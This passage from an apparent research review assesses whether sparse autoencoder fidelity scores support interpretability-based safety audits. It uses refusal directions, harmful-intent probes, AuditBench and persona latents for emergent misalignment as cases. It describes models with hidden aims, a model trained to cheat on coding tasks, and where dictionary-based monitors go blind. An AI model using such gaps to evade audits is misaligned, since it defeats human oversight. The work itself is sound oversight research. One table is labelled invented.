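*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies the effect of reconstruction errors on generated text as a gap in the field's measurements. Next-token scores don't measure this effect, and they don't always agree with each other. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that lowers the model's loss when spliced in, although its KL divergence is 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE and its reconstruction error is nearly twice as high. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help prediction, and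 argues that the higher KL isn't a sign of worse reconstruction. That argument is fair only if the goal is better prediction rather than a faithful copy of the model.

### Loss recovered after little training

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens and ran the SAEBench tests on each. The table shows results for a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, about 80 of them active per token. The interpretability score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires. The probing score measures how accurately a concept can be detected from one latent. The unlearning score measures how well suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject without harming other knowledge.

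| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Interpretability | Probing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.732 | 0.041 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.101 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.729 | 0.024 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.065 |

A hundredfold increase in data raises loss recovered by 0.008. The other scores change more, but in no consistent direction, and because each row reports a single run, much of that change could be noise.

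Loss recovered looks nearly constant partly because of its scale. The share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover drops from 2.1% to 1.3%, so the SAE trained on the least data increases the loss by about 60% more than the one trained on the most. Rounding also makes the scores less precise. The Gemma scores throughout the paper fall on steps of about 0.0016, as they would if the software rounded each loss to the nearest 1/64 of a nat. If so, zeroing the activations adds about 9.5 nats, the loss increase from using the SAE falls from roughly 0.20 to 0.125 nats, and the last two rows of the table differ by a single rounding step.

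The latents changed much more than loss recovered did with additional data. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a smaller-data SAE with one in the 500-million-token SAE. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions had the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents were shared after 5 million tokens, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore have almost the same loss recovered but largely different latents.

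Without a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens, it is hard to say how far 28.9% falls short, because earlier research found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts also learn different features. It is also unclear how much of the change comes from the data. The paper describes using each activation once while keeping the number of training steps fixed, but both can't be true if the batch size is fixed. If the runs with less data were also shorter, some latents may not have converged.

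Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing the training activations for variety instead of at random. At 5 million tokens, loss recovered for the SAE in the table fell from 0.979 to 0.951, while its interpretability score hardly changed. Interpretability was higher with the varied data in 79% of all their comparisons. A varied sample gives unusual activations more weight than they have in ordinary text, so we would expect a lower average on ordinary text. But the SAE trained on varied data also used only 51 latents per token instead of 80, which would lower its fidelity whatever the data.

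### What averages do well

Averaged scores take little compute. The loss and KL scores need only a few runs of the model over unlabeled text, and FVU needs just one. Averages are also stable, with FVU varying little across five random starts, and they can detect small differences. In one of Deshpande's pairs, 2,048 sequences gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.988 to 0.993 for the ratio of the two KL divergences.

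This precision comes from running both SAEs on the same text. If each SAE's error varies between tokens with variance $\sigma^2$, and the two errors have correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Engels and colleagues found that different SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly. This is a problem for anyone who works with those tokens, but it means that comparing two SAEs' average scores takes fewer tokens when both are scored on the same text. If their per-token scores have a correlation of 0.9 and the tokens are independent, the comparison needs only a tenth as many tokens as one on two separate samples.

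Developers mostly use averages to choose between SAE settings. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with target L0s of 80 and 160 by averaging their scores over all the layers of a model. An average suits that decision because a developer wants the setting with the better overall trade-off, but someone using the SAE at one layer needs the score for that layer.

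Averages can also reveal broad differences that other tests miss. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a normal language model with SAEs trained on one with random weights. Automated ratings of the latents were only slightly better for the normal model, but its normalized KL score was much higher. They note that this is expected because a random model's predictions contain little for an SAE to preserve.

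But a ranking holds only for the kind of text it was measured on. The two Qwen1.5 SAEs, for example, ranked in opposite orders on chats and on the Pile.

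## Fidelity on the inputs a safety audit examines

Safety audits use dictionaries on text that is rare in ordinary evaluation data, such as requests for help with a crime or replies from a model trained to hide its aims. For example, *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviors, gives an AI agent latents that fire at layer 50 of the audited model on 50 prompts. The latents come from an SAE that the company Goodfire made for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The procedure keeps the 50 strongest latents at each token. A language model then discards latents that mark low-level or syntactic patterns and drops every token whose latents don't form a coherent group.

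If nothing in the resulting list is alarming, an auditor may conclude that the model wasn't representing anything alarming. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The auditor sees every relevant latent that fires on the audited inputs.
2. Whatever the latents leave out of an activation is in the reconstruction error.
3. If the dictionary's average fidelity is good, the error leaves out nothing important on those inputs.

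Filtering weakens the claim that the auditor sees everything relevant. If bad reconstructions tend to activate a jumble of unrelated latents, a coherence filter will remove the tokens where the dictionary works worst. Any information missing from the reconstruction is in the error by definition, because an activation is the sum of the two. But the auditor can also miss information that is in the reconstruction, if it is spread over dozens of latents with unrelated descriptions. High average fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that the auditor sees everything relevant, even if the evaluator measures it on the audited inputs.

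### How little an average guarantees about one concept

Let a concept correspond to a direction $r$ of length 1 in activation space, and let $w$ be the share of the variance that lies along it. The squared error along $r$ can't exceed the total squared error, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(r^\top e)^2}{V_r} \le \frac{\text{FVU}}{w},$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error and $V_r$ is the variance along $r$. The left side is the FVU for that one direction.

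The Pile SAE for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat has an FVU of 0.246 on chats. For a direction with 1% of the variance, the formula only bounds the FVU along it at 24.6. Omitting the direction from the reconstruction entirely would give an FVU of 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a complete loss. It would do so only for a direction with more than about a quarter of the variance, which is unlikely for any concept an auditor cares about.

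This does more harm when an auditor finds nothing than when an auditor finds something, because a silent latent gives the auditor nothing to check. When a latent fires, the auditor can check it by reading the text or by changing the latent's strength and watching the model's behavior.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a deployed safety classifier with 9 billion parameters and an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, this classifier caught only 30% of harmful ones.

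Imagine a latent with the same rates, and an auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance that the concept is present. If the latent fires, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.30}{0.1\times 0.30+0.9\times 0.01}\approx 77\%.$$

If it stays silent, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.70}{0.1\times 0.70+0.9\times 0.99}\approx 7\%.$$

An auditor who wants to conclude that something is absent needs to know how often the latent misses it, and FVU doesn't measure that.

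### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Researchers have tested dictionaries on one safety-relevant concept in detail. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and it has a strong influence on whether a chat model refuses. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the researchers calculated it at the last token of 64 pairs of requests. They then calculated it again from each SAE's reconstructions of the same activations. With $\hat r$ for the rebuilt direction,

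$$r-\hat r = \bar e_{\text{harmful}}-\bar e_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each $\bar e$ is the average error on one kind of request. An error that is the same on both kinds cancels, and random errors mostly average out. If $\hat r$ is far from $r$, the dictionary must be making errors that depend on whether the request is harmful.

The SAE trained on LmSys chats reconstructed the direction much more faithfully than the SAE trained on the Pile, although it explained only 5.7 percentage points more of the variance on chats. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the Pile SAE, which was trained on four times as much data.

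The gap was larger when the researchers allowed only a few latents. They ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average strength differed between harmful and harmless requests, then fitted the best combination of the top $k$ to the true direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate that direction better than the chat SAE did with one. One of the researchers had first noticed the problem in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which also needed many latents to represent the refusal direction.

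The researchers looked at the text that most strongly activated the top three latents in each SAE.

| SAE trained on | Difference in strength, harmful minus harmless | Where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| LmSys chats | 1.55 | Template tokens at the end of a harmful request |
| LmSys chats | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
| LmSys chats | −0.79 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless request |
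| Pile | 1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of a reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Newlines and some template tokens, often in chemistry text |
| Pile | −0.84 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The Pile latents respond differently to the two kinds of request, so the reconstruction keeps some of the information. But their descriptions mention newlines in chemistry text and the ends of replies, which would give an auditor little reason to think of refusal. The researchers say they interpreted these latents only briefly and could be wrong about some of them.

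They also found that an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. For refusal, then, matching the training text mattered more than matching the model. An auditor who lacks an SAE that matches both might therefore do better with one trained on the base model, if its training data resembles the audited transcripts.

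Galichin and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B with one of their base SAEs, trained only on pretraining text. They chose the latents whose strength rose most on harmful instructions in the chat model and fitted a combination of them to the refusal direction. The cosine similarity with that direction was 0.10 for one latent, 0.30 for eight and 0.51 for 64. For a best fit, the squared cosine is the share of the direction's squared length that the combination captures, so 64 latents captured about 26%. Sixty-four random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would reach a cosine of only about 0.17, so the chosen latents carry a real signal.

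The 64 latents chosen from the base model's activations on the same instructions reached only 0.34. Just five of them were among the 64 chosen from the chat model, so a list of refusal latents made from the base model would have been mostly wrong for the chat model.

Some of the shortfall comes from the test's design. Galichin and colleagues used only latents that fire more on harmful instructions, and allowed only positive weights. These restrictions would have excluded the latent in the Qwen dictionaries that marks the end of a harmless request, though it clearly helps describe the direction. They also measured the direction at the last token of the chat template, which would have been rare or absent in the SAE's training data. The Qwen comparison avoids this second problem because the training data for both of its SAEs included text in the chat template.

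A good result on this test would also not cover every form of the concept. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* compares directions calculated at a prompt's last token with directions calculated from the maximum over all its tokens. At the same layer of the same model, the two were nearly at right angles. Removing the last-token direction left the maximum-based direction almost intact, so a dictionary could preserve only one of them.

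### Why rare concepts get few latents

The Qwen comparison attributes the Pile SAE's poor result to the rarity of harmful instructions in its training text. Text that merely mentions harm is more common there. Consistent with this, the Pile latent closest to the refusal direction fired on harmful words wherever they occurred and was less specific to the end of a harmful request.

The training objective favors common concepts over rare ones, regardless of how dangerous they are. If a concept occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, and a latent for it would reduce the squared error by $\Delta$ each time, that latent reduces the average error by $p\Delta$. A dictionary of $N$ latents does best, roughly, by covering the $N$ concepts with the largest values of $p\Delta$. To have the same $p\Delta$ as a concept found on one token in 10,000, a concept found on one token in 10 million has to reduce the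 squared error by 1,000 times as much per occurrence.

Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries for its model Claude 3 Sonnet followed this pattern closely. The largest had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were active. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they also compared whether each one had a latent with how often its name appeared in text like the training data. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of active latents. If that rule held for a dictionary with 32,768 active latents, the threshold would be around one occurrence in 33,000 tokens.

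A concept without its own latent can still be in the reconstruction. One latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The combination is enough for a good fidelity score, but an auditor has to notice it and know what it means.

One solution is to make the concept more common in the SAE's training data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) searched the 34-million-latent dictionary for latents specific to biological weapons and found few. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. It then added synthetic text on biological weapons to the SAE's training data. The latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts now responded to discussion of modifying pathogens.

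Anthropic presents oversampling as a possible answer to what it calls the "feature coverage" problem, since covering every feature of a layer might take more computation than training the language model did. The note is an informal report with no fidelity scores. Oversampling also requires the developer to know which subject to add. Developers can do this for biological weapons, which they already worry about, but not for a behavior that nobody has thought of.

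If an SAE lacks latents for rare concepts, the directions of those concepts should end up in its reconstruction error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which advocates single-domain SAEs, hypothesizes that this explains a significant part of the error. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested a similar idea at Anthropic in 2024 in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained simple classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons from the latents, the raw activations or the SAE's error alone. The classifiers trained on the error did about as well as the others.

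This result is striking for premise 3 because the auditor was supposed to be able to ignore the error safely. But it doesn't prove that the dictionary lacked the concept. These SAEs had an L1 penalty, so shrinkage could explain the result. If a latent fires at 90% of the right strength, the other 10% of its contribution remains in the error, and a classifier can easily scale it back up. Bricken and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not investigate further. A simple test would be to correct the latents' strengths before calculating the error.

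### Detecting harmful intent

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with a practical safety task. They trained classifiers to tell whether a user meant harm from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included some with jailbreaks and some that quoted harmful text for an innocent purpose, such as counting the words. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks not in the training data.

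A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. Probes that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted them and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the new kinds.

The training data of the original Gemma Scope SAEs contained no replies written by the model. Smith and colleagues suspected this was the problem, so they trained new SAEs on real chats and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount, closing roughly half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. Anthropic's result with biological weapons was more encouraging, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic looked at what the latents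 represented and DeepMind looked at how well they classified.

In another test, more relevant to fidelity, the researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstructions, so each probe could use every latent at once. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than probes trained on the raw activations.

| SAE | Loss on training prompts | Loss on held-out prompts of the same kind | Loss on new kinds of prompt |
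|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction seems to preserve nearly everything the probe uses on familiar kinds of prompt, but the loss on new kinds is 27 times larger with the original SAE and 16 times larger with the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on chats removed less than a fifth of the loss on new kinds of prompt. So even a fidelity test designed for the right concept can give a misleadingly good result if its prompts are too similar to the ones used to set it up.

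If the losses are differences in AUROC, as seems likely, the probe on the original reconstructions scored about 0.95 on the new prompts. The classifier that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate had a similar AUROC, 0.94. These probes could catch more or less than that, because AUROC doesn't determine the share caught at a given false alarm rate.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard relevant information. That would be the natural reading, but the experiment leaves another possibility open.

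The probe was trained on reconstructions of familiar prompts, and it may have learned a direction that doesn't work on new ones, even though a better direction was available. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would show whether those reconstructions still contain the information.

Smith and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the poor results with a few latents. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, or it may represent misleading cues just as well as real ones. They suspect a mixture of these. They had used latents to find one misleading cue in their data, where only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such cues helped the linear probe too.

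Bricken and colleagues got a better result for latents on unfamiliar data. They translated biology prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted them to encodings such as base64. On these prompts, a classifier that used latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one that used raw activations. However, 90% of the SAE's training mix was biology text, so the SAE was specialized for the subject it was tested on. They also found that latents worked better when the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts matched the language model's own training data in whether speakers' turns were marked.

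*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested probes under four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift in the inputs. Latents looked promising in some uses, such as spotting misleading cues, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks that matter.

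An auditor with labeled examples of a behavior can therefore often train a probe on the raw activations instead of using a dictionary. Dictionaries are most attractive when there are no labeled examples because nobody knows what to look for. But without examples, an auditor also can't measure how well the dictionary preserves the concept, and has to rely on the general scores.

### A pretraining dictionary that found the right latents

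OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* is the best evidence that an SAE can work far from its training data. The paper applied an SAE trained only on pretraining documents run through the GPT-4o base model to fine-tuned chat versions. It searched the SAE's 2.1 million latents for those whose activation changed after fine-tuning, selected 1,000, and narrowed these to ten by testing each one's effect on behavior.

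In the main set of fine-tuned models, the average activation of the "toxic persona" latent over 44 prompts perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The latent could also give an early warning, since it was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% too.

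This seems to conflict with the poor results on refusal, but the dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the Qwen SAEs and 340 times as much training data. The concepts were also common in that data. The latents that affected misalignment responded to morally dubious characters, sarcasm and satirical bad advice, which are all much more common on the web than requests to a chatbot for help with a crime.

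Detecting one latent also requires much less of an SAE than reconstructing the whole activation. In a TopK SAE, if a latent is among the $k$ strongest, its strength depends on how far the activation extends along one encoder direction. The SAE can reconstruct most of the activation incorrectly without changing that latent's strength. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking particular latents during fine-tuning, states that reconstruction quality is "not directly used" in its method.

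Averaging over many tokens helps as well. If a latent's average strength differs between two models by a tenth of its standard deviation, nobody could see the difference at a single token. Over 5,000 independent tokens from each model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/5000}=0.02\,\sigma,$$

so the same difference stands out at five standard errors. An auditor comparing two models can use this, but an auditor looking for one deceptive sentence in a transcript can't.

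The researchers describe their case as a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the misbehavior, could reproduce it on demand and had a set of prompts that elicited it. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the model's representations should have stayed similar, with the misaligned ones among the most obvious changes. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the main persona latents were still in the top 100. But they don't know whether they could then identify which of those latents matter without knowing the behavior.

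Their appendix also reports that some models fine-tuned on data written by people gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, although the toxic persona latent was not very active in those models. Many of the answers were close to incoherent, so this may have been a different problem from emergent misalignment. An auditor who relied on that latent alone would still have missed the problem.

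A latent that can steer a model may still fail to detect anything. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows this in a toy model whose true concepts are known. For five pairs of concepts stored in opposite directions, adding the latent's direction changed the intended concept and little else, but deleting the latent had no effect. The decoder had learned the right direction, but the encoder didn't activate the latent when the concept was present. The persona latents passed both kinds of test.

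### Whether misbehavior looks unfamiliar from the inside

Auditors most want to detect behavior that a model shows only in unusual circumstances, such as acting against its developers once it has the chance. An SAE is more likely to work in those circumstances if the model's activations still resemble the ones it was trained on. Readers of the 2024 study that tested GPT-2 SAEs on contexts longer than those used in training disagreed about whether the activations would.

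One person argued that SAEs seem to get worse on even slightly unfamiliar data, which makes them a problematic tool for detecting a model that turns on its developers or pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. He thought they could still be useful for steering or for flagging activations that look abnormal. Another person replied that unusual behavior need not involve unusual activations. For example, a model pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar environment might still have quite ordinary activations.

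The persona results support the reply, at least for emergent misalignment, because the new and alarming behavior drew on characters and tones that the model had learned from ordinary text. In DeepMind's results, however, the reconstructions became much less useful for detecting harmful intent when the jailbreaks and datasets were new, even though the intent was the same, which supports the original worry.

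An auditor may also miss a concept that the model uses routinely, because the concept can be too rare in the SAE's training data to get its own latent. The refusal direction is part of how a chat model handles everyday requests, but the Pile SAE spread it over dozens of latents.

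## What published scores leave out and how to report by input type

Most auditors download SAEs from a released suite, a collection that covers many layers of a model, rather than training their own. They rely on the fidelity scores that the suite's developers published. Developers measure these scores on different kinds of text, sets of tokens and versions of the models.

### What the released suites state

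| Suite | Model | SAE training text | Tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, mostly base | Google's pretraining text | Start, end and padding |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, base and chat | Proprietary | Start, end and padding |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | SlimPajama | Start, end and padding |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, base except one | Qwen's pretraining text | Extreme norms, cut-off not given |
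| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, chat | FineWeb-Edu | None stated |

This report takes its account of the exclusions for Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope from Delisle and Tan. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes Llama Scope. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) calculates its main scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its FVU pools all tokens before dividing and uses the dataset mean as the baseline. Qwen3-Instruct SAE also uses 1,024-token contexts and the dataset mean, and its text is a tenth of a FineWeb-Edu sample, held out of training. Qwen3-Instruct SAE doesn't state whether its scores include first positions or high-norm tokens.

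This omission could matter a great deal. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Deng, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team found extreme norms most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. Qwen3-Instruct SAE covers the chat versions of both. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. One would expect this if a few high-norm tokens supplied most of the variance and the SAEs reconstructed them well at either setting. The developers averaged these scores over all layers, so other explanations are possible. Scoring the same SAEs without high-norm tokens would show whether those tokens explain the result.

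The developers chose chat models because these are closer to what people use, but they measured fidelity only on educational web pages. In a case study on harmful requests, they found a latent that raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate from 69% to 95% on unsafe prompts from one dataset and from 41% to 55% on another. This is evidence that the latent can steer the model, but it doesn't measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations on harmful requests.

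Qwen-Scope's account of training does not specify an evaluation text or report a fidelity score. It also omits the norm cut-off, so Delisle and Tan had to try three values of their own. The suite's proposed uses include classifying toxic text in several languages and training a model not to repeat itself endlessly. Anyone using the SAEs for these purposes would need to know their fidelity on toxic text and on repetitive replies.

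SAEBench doesn't fill this gap for chat models. Its unlearning test requires a chat model, but its other tests use base models, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026).

Even the L0 in an SAE's name depends on the evaluation text. Delisle and Tan ran Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on WikiText passages of at most 128 tokens. A layer 9 SAE with a labeled L0 of 75 activated 89 latents per token, while a layer 21 SAE matched its labeled L0 of 58.

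Their results also suggest that developers of any SAE suite could easily publish the share of variance held by the top direction at each layer. Readers could then convert between total FVU and content FVU. At layer 21, content FVU was 1.555 times total FVU for all four SAEs they tested, although the SAEs' widths differed by a factor of eight and their L0s ranged from 35 to 127. By the rule that content FVU equals total FVU divided by $1-w_1$, the top direction there holds about 36% of the variance, even with BOS excluded.

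### What Gemma Scope reports beyond pretraining text

Lieberum and colleagues scored several slices of data separately, but with different sets of measures. They report loss increase for different parts of the Pile, squared error and loss increase for different positions, and FVU and loss increase for chats. Their results show that the SAEs add most to the loss on Europarl, but not whether they also reconstruct its activations worst.

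For the chat results, the researchers scored both the model's replies and the prompts, which came from the data Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These prompts are probably typical of a chat model's training, so the scores are weak evidence about jailbreaks or other unusual requests. On the prompts, splicing in a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss, as it had for Mistral and the first Gemma in July 2024.

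Their FVU for prompts combines the user's words with the template tokens that introduce the reply. Those template tokens might be much easier or harder to reconstruct than the user's words, and the combined score would not show it. When they trained the comparison SAEs on the chat model, they left out the template tokens that introduce the user's turn, because these have very long activation vectors and are the same in every document.

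The comparison SAEs are not fully matched either, because their training text contained no real conversations. The small gap in loss between the base and chat SAEs therefore doesn't show how much training an SAE on real replies could help.

### A report by slice

A report for auditors could give separate scores for seven slices of the data: pretraining text, user turns, assistant replies, template tokens, first positions, other high-norm tokens and the prompts used in the audit. Some tokens belong to several slices. The BOS token, for example, is in the first position and often has a high norm.

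An evaluator could count each token once by putting it in the first group it fits. The first group would be tokens at the first position, and the second would be other tokens whose norm is above a stated cut-off. The third would be all remaining tokens in the audited prompts, including template tokens, because a chat model may represent a decision to refuse at the template tokens after the request. The fourth would be the remaining template tokens in ordinary conversations. All other tokens would be grouped by source.

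For the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the evaluator should measure every input type's spread around the same fixed mean. Publishing each input type's average squared error and average squared distance from that mean would let readers calculate FVU for any mix of input types.

The loss and KL scores need more care, because an error at one token can affect predictions much later. One solution is to splice in the SAE only at the slice's tokens and score the model's later predictions, leaving out its predictions of the user's words. For user turns, this measures how reconstructing the prompt affects the reply. If the evaluator samples the replies from the model at temperature 1, the loss increase and KL divergence should agree on average, so a large gap between them would indicate too small a sample or a mistake in the code.

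All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe an SAE with learned thresholds that was trained on a base model with web text, then applied to the chat model. The second number in each pair is for a matched SAE trained on the chat model with a mix of web text and conversations. The evaluation uses 1,000 web documents, 2,000 conversations and 300 audited prompts.

| Slice (invented data) | Tokens | L0 | FVU | Loss increase | Mean KL | 99th percentile of KL |
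|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 1,000,000 | 60 / 61 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| User turns | 200,000 | 66 / 62 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
| Assistant replies | 600,000 | 70 / 63 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Template tokens | 10,000 | 95 / 50 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.02 | 1.5 / 0.2 |
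| First positions | 3,300 | 40 / 38 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| Other high-norm tokens | 3,500 | 6,000 / 45 | 14 / 0.01 | 0.21 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 2.4 / 0.3 |
| Audited prompts | 30,000 | 67 / 63 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 6.1 / 5.8 |

A typical release would include only the first row, where the two SAEs are almost equally good. On assistant replies, the transferred SAE uses more latents and leaves 28% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the matched SAE. The mismatch accounts for about a fifth of that 28%, and the rest would remain even with a matched SAE of this design.

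The mismatch causes most of the error on template tokens and high-norm tokens. The high-norm tokens activate thousands of latents, and their reconstruction is far worse than returning the mean activation. An auditor could briefly fine-tune the SAE on the chat model, or leave the model's own activations in place at these tokens.

Reconstructions at first positions have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of only 0.01, yet splicing them in harms later predictions more than splicing in reconstructions of the user turns. The matched SAE does no better. Gao and colleagues found the same combination of low FVU and greater harm at the first tokens they studied.

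The audited prompts have nearly the same FVU as user turns (0.26 compared with 0.25), but their mean KL is 0.06 nats higher. The last column shows that the divergence is at least 6.1 nats at 1% of the scored tokens, which adds at least 0.061 to the mean. The other 99% therefore average at most 0.05, the same as for user turns. Since the matched SAE has almost the same problem, retraining on more conversations is unlikely to solve it. The auditor should read the replies at those tokens to find out whether they come from a few prompts or many.

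### Are matched SAEs too expensive?

Most auditors could not afford to train a matched suite of SAEs for every fine-tuned model. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute to make Gemma Scope, whose main release contains more than 400 SAEs. They trained comparison SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at only three of its 42 layers.

But an audit that reads one layer needs a matched SAE only for that layer. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google processor, when training an SAE with 131,000 latents. At that speed, their usual 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours. Collecting the activations takes more time, and storing all 8 billion for one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes.

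An auditor who lacks the resources for this could fine-tune the existing SAE and use the result as the comparison. If fine-tuning greatly reduces the error on a slice, at least that much of the original error was avoidable. If it doesn't reduce the error, the evidence is weaker, because the training may have been too short.

### How noisy would the scores be?

A slice with 300 prompts gives a less precise average than a million tokens of web text. Chanin provides a useful way to decide which differences to take seriously. He ran several SAEBench tests on one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times each, changing only the random seed. If the five scores have standard deviation $s$, two single-run scores must differ by

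$$2.78\times\sqrt{2}\times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be distinguishable at 95% confidence. The factor 2.78 allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
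| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal measures how much of a bias deliberately introduced into a classifier disappears when researchers suppress certain latents. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether suppressing the latents for one concept harms that concept's classifier but not the others. The smallest reliable difference in targeted probe perturbation is nearly as large as the score itself. The more stable version of probing uses many more datasets but also fits its classifiers differently, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement in stability.

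Repeating a test won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. When Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, their scores on both suppression tests at 500 latents fell during training, so an SAE that had barely started training could score higher than the finished one.

Chanin's results are more encouraging for reconstruction scores. Mean squared error separated the four SAEs more clearly than any other measure. In a harder test, he used three random starts to train each of four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, whose nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation. He could confidently tell differences between the variants from chance variation on only seven of 34 measures, four of which were the standard reconstruction measures. A report by slice uses measures of this kind, but Chanin didn't test how stable they are on a few hundred prompts.

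For small slices, most of the noise would come from the choice of prompts. Suppose the KL divergence, averaged within each prompt's reply, has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across the 300 audited prompts. The standard error of the overall mean is then

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{300}}\approx 0.029.$$

The difference of 0.06 nats between audited prompts and user turns is only about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. An evaluator should report a confidence interval beside the score, using the number of prompts rather than tokens as the sample size. With only ten prompts, publishing all ten results would be better than publishing an average and a percentile.

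### Who chooses the slices?

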